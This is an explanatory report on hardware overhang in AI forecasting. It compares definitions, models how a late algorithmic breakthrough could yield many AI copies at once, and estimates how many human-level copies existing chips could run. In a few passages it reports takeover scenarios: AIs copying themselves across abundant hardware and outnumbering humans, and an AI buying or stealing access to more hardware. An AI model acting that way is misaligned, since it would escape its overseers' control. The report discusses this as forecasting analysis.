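# Hardware overhang: what happens if the algorithm for AGI is found after computing power has become abundant

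## What is a hardware overhang?

In a hardware overhang, enough computer chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone completes the software for the first one. Suppose a research group finishes a program today that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and that the program runs on one ordinary server. Companies have already installed millions of such servers for other work, so the group needs only another server to run a second copy. If the owners of, say, two million servers turned over 1% of them, 20,000 copies could start work as soon as the files arrived. If the program instead needed 100,000 servers to run, all two million together could support only 20 copies, and running any more would require more chips.

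The difference matters to AI forecasters because it affects how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. Stating it exactly requires some terms, mostly about computing power.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute, or computing power, has two measures that are easy to confuse. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so a count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the rate of work. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study that models strategic competition in AI, treats the two as a stock and a flow. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds) at full speed.

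Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, against a large body of data until its output is good. Inference is running the finished model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 would need about 3,200 years to do that much computation. A cluster of 24,000 would need about seven weeks if every chip ran at full speed all the time, but in practice they do not, so it would take longer.

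Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. In a comment on *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, an outside reader guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took 10,000 GPUs (the type of chip that most AI work uses) to train and about 8 to run. The commenter also expects the gap to widen, and the reasoning for that is more solid. A model three times as large takes three times as much compute to run but nine times as much to train. This follows from a rule of thumb that also appears in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of data points. If developers increase D in proportion to N, training compute grows with the square of N, while the compute for each word of output grows only in proportion to N.

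A trained model is a file, and duplicating a file costs almost nothing. But the supply of chips for inference limits the number of copies, meaning running instances that each work at about the speed of one person. In this debate, the copies are usually of an AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

Chips are only part of the explanation, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, at which rate a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range of two to six times a year. The kind of overhang described above is possible only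 because a better algorithm works on chips that are already installed, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. Developers can use an improved training method in the next training run, and a more efficient inference method cuts running costs at once.

Takeoff, finally, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the term much of its currency, sorts takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. A reading guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, reproduces his schematic equation:

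rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A stock of chips that are idle or can be diverted from other uses lowers recalcitrance, since adding hardware is an easy way to make a working system do more. One commenter on the guide objected that such a stock is a one-off gain, and that developers would probably have used it up before reaching human level. That depends on whether the chips were of any use to AI before the decisive piece of software existed, which the equation does not address.

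### The AI Impacts definition and its alternative

Most later writers start from the definition in a short AI Impacts entry, *Hardware overhang* (2018). By this definition, there is an overhang if "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time someone develops the software to run them. According to the entry, if people repurpose this hardware, then as soon as one powerful AI system exists, a large number of them probably do, and this might amplify the impact of human-level AI.

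The definition concerns running systems and doesn't specify what training the first one required. It measures the hardware against software someone has actually written, including its inefficiencies, rather than the best software anyone could write.

AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which developers complete the software before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first powerful system would then be very expensive, and powerful systems would remain rare. The program that needs 100,000 servers is an example. The number of copies running would grow only as quickly as chips became cheaper or more plentiful, or as developers made the program more efficient.

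How long the rarity would last is open to dispute. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes an AI that takes up a significant fraction of the world's computing power. That AI might be clever enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs, which might lead "pretty quickly" to a thousand AIs that think far faster than people. In support, the page notes that a data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human needs about as much as a large light bulb. This comparison suggests that AI could become much more efficient, but it doesn't show how fast an AI could find the improvements.

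The idea is older than the 2018 entry. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a late software breakthrough would be more sudden than an early one. Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a similar "computing overhang" in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling according to Moore's law while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, tremendous amounts of cheap computing power are already available. The AIs copy themselves across this hardware, soon outnumber humans, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

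In that story the overhang builds up because the software is late. The AI Impacts wording is broader, since it requires only that the chips be there. Chips might have piled up for years to serve video, banking and web search while researchers looked for an idea. Or training the first system might have required so many chips that, once training ends, the same chips can run many copies of it. *If Anyone Builds It* also makes this second point, that if computing power limits building AIs but not running them, finishing the training run frees the hardware. Both cases end in a hardware overhang, but the second would give much more warning, because a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips is harder to overlook than an idea in someone's notebook.

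### Other meanings of the term

Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI strategy, complained in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) that researchers were using "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" in several incompatible ways. When he asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. He argued that the claim therefore has no content until someone specifies the methods.

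Two estimates in *GATE* show how much depends on this. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that a human being performs around 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Tom Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times larger than necessary if algorithms can match the brain's efficiency in learning, but ten billion times too small if Davidson's median is right. Stein-Perlman's objection to his friends' answer is therefore a good one, but it has less force against the AI Impacts definition, which concerns how many instances of the software, as it stands on the day it is completed, existing chips could run.

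Stein-Perlman proposed measuring a compute overhang by how much larger developers could make the biggest training runs at short notice, though he thought it better still to avoid the term or define it at every use. In his view, forecasters need to know how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted, not the global supply of chips. AI Impacts used the term in a similar sense in *Cruxes for overhang*, which asks what would happen if a government restricted training runs and later lifted the restriction. It defines the overhang as how far leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially by enlarging training runs, and measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute. AI Impacts has therefore published two quite different definitions, five years apart. In a reply to a comment on the post, the writer acknowledged that "overhang"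 had also meant that inference is cheap, but thought this usage had become less common.

A commenter replying to Stein-Perlman pointed out that his proposal has little to do with fast and slow takeoff, the context in which Bostrom had used the term, and suggested splitting the concept at the arrival of AGI. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that researchers could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest size attainable in the short term. This could already be true in two ways. Current algorithms, with obvious modifications, might lead to AGI with less than a Manhattan Project's worth of scaling. If they don't, significant insights that would make this possible might be within reach. A post-AGI overhang is the room for improvement that remains when the first AGI runs on clumsy algorithms. After a correction, the commenter defined it as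 the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and the system that AI-assisted research could soon produce with the same amount of training compute.

Another reply listed seven things its writer used the term for. They included the chance that a few hackers in a garage outdo the top laboratories, the likelihood that controls on chips would change the course of research, and the difference between the compute needed to build an advanced system and the compute needed to run it. Only this difference comes close to AI Impacts' definition.

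*Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. An AGI could then run on a small fraction of the readily available hardware, which brings this definition close to that of AI Impacts. But the entry's main example involves neither many copies nor a sudden jump. A benchmark problem in production planning became solvable about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. If spread evenly over the fifteen years, the algorithmic gain comes to about a doubling every year, which is impressive progress but would not have surprised anyone.

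In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but have not done so because no one has realised that it is possible. He feared that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, would set off projects a hundred times larger within months, since companies could quickly afford larger training runs.

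### A case that divides the definitions

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a post by the pseudonymous devrandom, estimates that the cluster of about 24,000 GPUs Meta used to train the language model Llama 3 70B could run about 1.2 million copies of it at once. The post assumes that the same ratio of copies to GPUs would hold for an AGI. Commenters disputed the figure, mainly because each copy also needs its own memory. One commenter put a very large model at ten GPUs per copy, and at that ratio a cluster of the same size would run 2,400 copies.

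Suppose a laboratory trains the first AGI this way, with familiar methods and every chip it can buy or rent. Under the AI Impacts definition, there is a hardware overhang because the chips to run many copies, whether 1.2 million or 2,400, exist on the day training ends. Under Stein-Perlman's definition, there is none, because the laboratory could not quickly have made the training run larger. There is also none under the wiki's definition, because no new algorithm has made better use of the chips, or under Jones's, because nobody overlooked anything.

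The opposite can also happen. A government could cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for some years while factories keep making chips, then lift the cap, and laboratories could reach 10²⁸ FLOP within months. By Stein-Perlman's measure, that is an overhang of two orders of magnitude. But if the resulting AGI needs an entire data centre for each copy, there is no hardware overhang, and there will be few powerful systems at first.

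From here on, this report uses "hardware overhang" as AI Impacts does, to mean that enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist when the software for the first one is complete. It uses "training overhang" for what Stein-Perlman proposed, the amount by which the largest training run could quickly be enlarged with chips and money already available. The two need separate names because the first concerns how many copies of a finished system could run, while the second concerns how much more compute could go into making the next one. They can also move in opposite directions. A company that spends heavily on ever larger training runs uses up its training overhang, since less room remains for a sudden increase, but the chips it buys add to the stock that could run copies of a finished system.

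## Why would a late breakthrough be sudden and an early one gradual?

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) reply to forecasters who tried to use the price of computing power to predict when AI would arrive, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec and the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. They reduce the forecasters' reasoning to two premises. The first is that processing power exceeding that of the human brain will be inexpensive within several decades. The second is that researchers will then probably need no more than two decades to write software with broadly human-level abilities. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

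Sandberg called this the "hardware argument" in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk. His version uses looser dates and adds a step, in which human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion (AI systems designing ever better AI systems) by 2070. He found it plausible that hardware would become cheap enough, and moderately plausible that an explosion would follow human-level AI. He doubted the step from cheap hardware to working software. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often gave bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

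He suspected that a shortage of ideas was the main constraint. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers often can't move on until an experiment has finished. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten years. If so, progress will be slow and intermittent, and cheap hardware won't produce human-level AI on schedule.

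Many critics of the hardware argument stop at that point. Shulman and Sandberg went on to ask what would happen on the day the software finally worked. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A working AI gets more done with more hardware. It can run faster, think more powerfully or exist in more copies.
2. Computing power goes on getting cheaper while researchers look for the software.
3. If the software is easy, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as a leading project can afford to run it, on something like the largest supercomputer of the day. Little computing power is left for further copies, so the explosion can at first go no faster than hardware grows.
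4. If the software is hard, hardware passes the necessary level years before the software is ready. The finished system can then run as many copies, or as one much faster or larger system, immediately.

An optimist about software should therefore expect an early and fairly smooth transition, and a pessimist a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is late but smooth. The late ingredient need not be an algorithm, either. If people try to copy human brains into software and neuroscience holds them up, chips pile up in the meantime just the same. (He also considered some policies, including a deliberate slowing of Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want that.)

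### From the talk to Bostrom's formula

In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) take up the case of a late breakthrough. They give two reasons why machines might take control from humans suddenly: the computing overhang and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that improves itself also becomes better at making the next improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already combined the two in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In his most abrupt scenario, the first AI able to benefit from improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

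These ideas fit Bostrom's formula, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he thought recalcitrance might be very low for algorithms as well as for hardware if researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the AI might then "leapfrog from below to radically above human level". Everything people have written is a third stock, which a capable AI could read quickly.

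He expected optimization power to rise at the same time. A human-level system would attract money and researchers, and eventually it would contribute most of its own improvement, a point he called the crossover. He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months to years), though he did not rule out a slow one lasting decades or centuries.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes part of the support for this. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Bostrom assumed that hardware capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, but the effort had been increasing. If each doubling took more work than the last, recalcitrance was rising, and a self-improving AI might face the same trend. This is a stronger objection to a long explosion than to a sudden start, because the chips already installed don't need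 to be designed.

### How a delay turns into copies

A small model shows how much depends on the delay. Let A(t) be the compute available for running AI at time t, and let N(t) be the compute that one copy needs with the best method known at that time. Then:

copies = A(t) / N(t)

Suppose researchers know the method but can't yet afford to run it, so that progress is compute-gated. They start the first system when A has risen to equal N, and the ratio begins near 1. Now suppose instead that progress is idea-gated. A passes the amount the method will need, but nobody finds the method until D years later. If A doubles every d years, then:

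copies at arrival = 2^(D/d)

This is simply the factor by which A grew during the delay. The table gives the result for three growth rates.

| Growth of available compute | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 60% a year | 10 | 110 | 12,000 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 380 | 145,000 | 21 billion |

The middle rate is the growth of computing power over several decades, according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. The other two are assumptions. Doubling every 2.5 years is for a world where chips get cheaper and budgets stay level, and doubling every 7 months is for one where buyers also spend much more each year. If falling prices account for a doubling every 2.5 years, higher spending has to supply the rest of the faster rate. Spending would have to grow about 95-fold in 5 years, 9,000-fold in 10 and,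 to reach the 21 billion in the corner, 80-million-fold in 20, which is more money than anyone has.

Suppose compute doubles every 2.5 years in two worlds. In the early world, researchers have the method from the start and can run 1 copy in year 0, 16 in year 10 and 256 in year 20. In the late world, they find the method in year 20 and can run 256 copies that same day. Both worlds then have the same number of copies, unless the early copies have sped up research or chipmaking, in which case the early world is ahead. But people in the late world have not had twenty years to watch a small AI population grow and learn how to deal with it.

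Even 256 copies might not amount to an explosion. Suppose 1,000 people work on improving AI, each copy contributes as much as one of them, and recalcitrance stays constant. By Bostrom's formula, one copy speeds up progress by 0.1%, 256 copies speed it up by about a quarter, and 145,000 copies make it 146 times as fast. The crossover, where the copies contribute as much as the people, comes at about 1,000 copies, or ten doublings from a single copy. An early breakthrough would take 25 years to reach it at the slow rate and just under 6 at the fast one, while a breakthrough that came ten doublings later would reach it on the first day.

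Useful software can be very far from that point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search 10% faster. If the company's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the faster search saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only that much sooner.

The model depends on an unstated choice about whose chips count towards A. If a leading project controls 1% of the world's suitable chips and has just enough to run one copy, the world could run 100. An arrival limited by compute is therefore gradual for the project that achieves it, but somewhat less gradual if the owners of the other chips hand them over.

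### Does research run in series?

The long delay depends on Sandberg's claim that adding researchers doesn't speed up the search for the missing idea much. If it did, cheap hardware would shorten the delay, because investors would expect a larger payoff and hire more people to look for the idea.

Some evidence supports his view. *Superintelligence 6* looks at renewable energy, an example chosen before seeing the data. Public funding rose steeply around 1980, after the 1979 oil crisis, yet measures of technical progress showed surprisingly little response. This is only one field, judged by eye, and progress in hardware such as solar panels may not resemble the search for an algorithm. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, includes a milder version of the effect in its modelling. It calls this the "stepping on toes effect",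 meaning diminishing returns when more researchers work in parallel.

One model makes the speed of research proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, ten times as many people work ten times as fast. If it is 0.5, they work about 3.2 times as fast. If it is 0, research runs strictly in series and extra people add nothing. Sandberg's comparison of 10,000 people for one year with 1,000 people for ten requires only that λ be less than 1. That is easy to believe, but a delay of decades needs a λ closer to 0, which the comparison doesn't establish.

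The premise is also a problem for the other half of the argument, because if human researchers get in each other's way, so will copies of an AI. With λ at 0.5, multiplying the research workforce by 256 makes research only 16 times as fast, and with λ at 0 it makes no difference. Shulman and Sandberg's argument requires research to be serial enough before the breakthrough to keep the idea from being found for years, yet parallel enough afterwards for many copies to cause an intelligence explosion.

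They have two possible replies. One is to use the spare compute for speed. A system that thinks 256 times as fast finishes a long chain of reasoning 256 times sooner, even if none of the steps can run in parallel. Its experiments would still take time, however, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected on similar grounds that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. The other reply is that finding one rare insight is serial work, while the engineering that follows is not. That seems plausible, since a team can divide a known list of improvements among its members but can't divide a single insight. It is still an additional assumption, and the size of the explosion depends on it.

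Estimates of the returns differ widely. At the pessimistic end, Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In Forethought's model, progress accelerates if a parameter r is greater than 1, and r depends on how fast improvements get harder to find and how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from the empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome the diminishing returns. Even if it couldn't, a sudden supply of 145,000 capable workers would be a shock, because most jobs aren't research and a company can assign copies to separate accounts or customers without their getting in one another's way.

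### Is the missing idea the last piece?

So far N has been a fixed number that appears on the day of the discovery. That is realistic only if the insight arrives when everything else is ready and the first program built on it is about as efficient as any later one will be. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found the scenario of a last key insight conceivable but thought that such things rarely happen on a large scale, and added that the reasoning isn't specific to intelligence, since one could tell the same story about any project. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an extremely low base rate for large jumps across all technologies and finds no convincing reason to think they are more likely in AI, though it leaves the question open.

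The first program is also likely to be inefficient, which leaves a gap in Sandberg's claim about late but smooth transitions. After the 20-year delay that gave 256 copies, the project can run only one copy at first if the first working version needs 256 times as much compute as the mature one will. If engineers then cut the requirement threefold each year and the chips stay the same, the project reaches 256 copies in about five years, so the transition takes years even though the breakthrough came late.

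Sandberg measured lateness from when hardware passes "human equivalence", but the relevant date is when hardware passes what the actual program needs. That could be decades later if the program is much less efficient than a brain. A pessimist about software could reasonably expect both a long search and an inefficient program. A delay also builds up little overhang if chips stop improving. If available compute doubled only every ten years, a 20-year wait would provide enough to run four copies of the program.

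A sudden arrival is still possible. A group might find an idea that works efficiently from the first day, or might spend years refining an idea on small problems before trying it on a large one. But the suddenness then comes from how the group developed its program, and a long period of hardware growth doesn't guarantee it.

### Would weaker versions already be using the chips?

In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues against the idea that AGI will arrive late and without precursors. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would itself transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Christiano's "slow"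 takeoff is still quick by ordinary standards. His test, as reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output will double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

If weaker versions of the program are worth running, their owners will already be running them when the final version arrives, and it will take their place on the machines. Suppose the available chips can run 256 copies of either version. If each old copy did 80% of the work of a new one, the replacement raises total output from the equivalent of about 205 new copies to 256, a gain of 25%. If each old copy did 1%, output rises a hundredfold. The hardware overhang is the same in both cases, because the same chips run the same number of copies, so the size of the jump depends on how good the previous software was.

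Weaker versions would also help researchers find the missing idea, which would shorten D. They make a sudden arrival harder to reconcile with the bottom row of the table, because buyers will increase their spending on chips 95-fold in five years only if the chips make money, and AI chips would most likely make that money from AI.

One objection to Bostrom is that developers would have used up any spare hardware before reaching human level. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raised a similar objection about reading. If a human-level AI can read the whole internet in a short time, why didn't its less intelligent predecessors read it while their developers were improving them? Someone replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, but conceded that this only moves the problem, since one must then explain why the algorithm's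 usefulness jumps. The overhang can't explain that, because spare chips only multiply the effect of a jump in software.

Some algorithms improve suddenly in this way. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n. For n = 100 that is about 10³⁰ steps, and buying more chips will not make it practical. A method that needs n³ steps would solve the same problem in a million, which a laptop can do in a moment. There may be no useful method in between. No one knows whether general intelligence contains such a bottleneck, and economically important examples from other fields are hard to name.

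Yudkowsky gives the first nuclear reactor as an example of a physical system that behaves similarly. Enrico Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would need between 56 and 57 layers to sustain a chain reaction. On the day of the test, the neutron level rose and flattened out each time his team pulled the control rod a little further, until one more pull set it doubling every two minutes. A pile with 98% of the layers would not have produced that growth. Yudkowsky uses the pile only as a simple example before turning to a more complicated process, and says he is not arguing by analogy. His evidence about intelligence comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests to him that large gains in ability needn't require exponentially more effort.

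Gradualists answer that natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not technological skill, so an ape with most of the mental equipment for technology might still have been bad at it. AI developers try to make every version useful, and a version with most of the ability should find buyers. This is a good reply when the weaker versions can be sold, but it is less convincing for an approach that stays in the laboratory because it can't yet compete with existing products. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, expects the precursors of a new kind of AI to be in that position. Christiano himself still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

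## How many copies could existing chips run at once?

Calculating the number of copies from the previous section's formula requires estimates of A, the compute available, and N, the compute that one copy needs. Researchers have counted the world's AI chips to within a factor of about two. Their estimates of the compute a human-level program would need differ by a factor of many thousands, so most of the uncertainty is in N.

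### What one copy needs

Nobody has a human-level program to measure, so most estimates start from the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His main approach counts signals between brain cells. A neuron signals by firing a short electrical pulse, called a spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. The estimate is a product of three quantities:

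compute = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each event, the whole brain requires between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The FLOP per event is the most speculative of these numbers. Simulating every molecule would take enormously more computation, so the answer depends on how much biological detail can be left out without losing the brain's abilities.

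Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. He scaled up from parts of the nervous system that software can already imitate, such as the retina. He also estimated an upper limit from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He warned that these are rough estimates and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

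In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure of at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He starts from Carlsmith's formula and takes the low end of nearly every term. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from treating all neurons as if they had as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and 1 FLOP per spike to 100, since on one plausible account these cells compute little more than a few ANDs and ORs.

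Byrnes considers even this a very conservative upper bound, because engineers who understood the brain's learning algorithm would write it directly for silicon instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes orders of magnitude longer. He would lower the bound by another factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, though he admits he offers no justification for that number. He also gives the example of a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, and struggled to make it run on a 3 GHz PC, although less accurate emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s.

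An RTX 4090, the best gaming graphics card when Byrnes was writing, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He therefore gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run an AGI, meaning a system as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed. But his estimate was for about three years after people had widely learned how to build such a system. The hardware overhang depends on the first working version, which could be much less efficient. Byrnes doubts that the first AGI must be so large that it barely fits on the largest cluster, because researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on big ones. That is a fair point about where someone might find the idea, but it gives no estimate of how inefficient the first version would be.

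His main doubt, which is more serious, is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of work, and make up for it with brute force. The brain's computation is an upper bound on what AGI needs only if researchers know how to do what the brain does.

Forecasters expect a higher number. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, 108 people had answered *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the computing power needed five years after the first demonstration of a human-level system. The median later fell to 1.6 × 10¹⁷, with 126 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹. Byrnes thought the 2023 median was too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. He suspected that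 some forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms before AGI. He also noted that the Metaculus question sets a much lower bar than von Neumann, and that a very large language model might clear it by brute force. The two numbers may therefore both be reasonable guesses about different machines.

### What the world has

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, publishes the most detailed count of AI chips. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running at that date if the lag is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. *AI chips*, a page of Epoch AI's latest findings, reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The stock in late 2026 is therefore probably more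 than twice as large, but the page has no new total.

The count covers dedicated AI chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the typical error at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The count also leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors. Byrnes had seen a figure of 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards sold by early 2023, a few months after the card came out. Together, those cards have only about as much computing power as 11,000 H100s, so including them would hardly change the total. But if Byrnes is right about how much compute an AGI needs, each card could run one at close to human speed, and most were in private homes, where no company or government could easily reach them.

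The table divides three versions of the stock by the three estimates, using the round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100. The last column shows how many copies one leading developer, OpenAI, could run on the chips it already uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Compute for one copy | All chips sold (20 million) | Chips running (16 million) | Chips OpenAI used (1.7 million) |
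|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 200 million | 160 million | 17 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 20 million | 16 million | 1.7 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Metaculus, 2023) | 67,000 | 53,000 | 5,800 |

The later Metaculus median would nearly double the bottom row, but the spread of that forecast is more informative. The running chips could support about 45 million copies at the lower quartile and only about 300 copies at the upper quartile. They could support 16 copies at 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it unlikely that more than that much computing power would be needed.

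AI Impacts never said how many systems count as "many". One possible threshold is the 1,000 copies that matched the human researchers in the previous section's example. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could support that many if each copy needed less than 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and OpenAI alone could if each needed less than 1.7 × 10¹⁸. All three rows of the table are below both limits. But the upper quartile on Metaculus is above the first limit, so the forecasters collectively give at least a one in four chance that all those chips together could not support 1,000 copies.

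Every entry in the table would double if the software could run on 8-bit numbers. The table assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which is an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, the less precise format that Epoch uses to compare chips.

### Memory is often scarcer than arithmetic

Dividing the chips' total FLOP/s by the FLOP/s each copy needs assumes that every chip can hold the program and fetch its data quickly enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith states this assumption and warns that his estimates alone can't show whether a particular computer would match a brain. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

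An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Newer chips have more memory, but each also counts as more than one H100. Nvidia's B200 has 180 GB and is a little over twice as fast, so its memory per H100-equivalent is about the same.

To gauge how much memory a human-level system would need, Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information, far less than its 100 trillion synapses might suggest. He raised this to 100 GB in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He stood by his odds for the gaming PC in the same update, although 100 GB is more than an RTX 4090 or an H100 can hold.

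The memory of 16 million H100s could hold about 13 million copies if each needs 100 GB of its own, although the chips are fast enough to run 160 million at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. Byrnes thinks each copy might need 10 to 100 terabytes if, contrary to his view, it must store something for every synapse. Memory would then limit the total to between 13,000 and 130,000 copies, close to the figure in the Metaculus row of the table, even though the estimate of FLOP/s per copy is unchanged.

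Copies of a language model avoid part of this problem by sharing parameters, which a group of chips can store once and use for many conversations at the same time. Each copy still needs its own working memory, which holds what it has read and written and grows as the task goes on. If each copy learned continually, as people do, it might also need its own version of the parameters, and then the copies could share very little.

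How fast a chip can read its memory also matters. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte (10¹⁵ FLOP per second divided by 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second). Chips that serve many copies from shared parameters can reuse each number they fetch, but a copy's private memory is useful only to that copy. If the program does one multiplication and one addition on each two-byte number it reads, it does 1 FLOP per byte, and over 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Byrnes thinks this would be less of a problem for a brain-like system because most of its memories lie dormant at any moment. People often fail to make a connection until someone jogs their memory, which suggests that they don't search everything they know with each thought.

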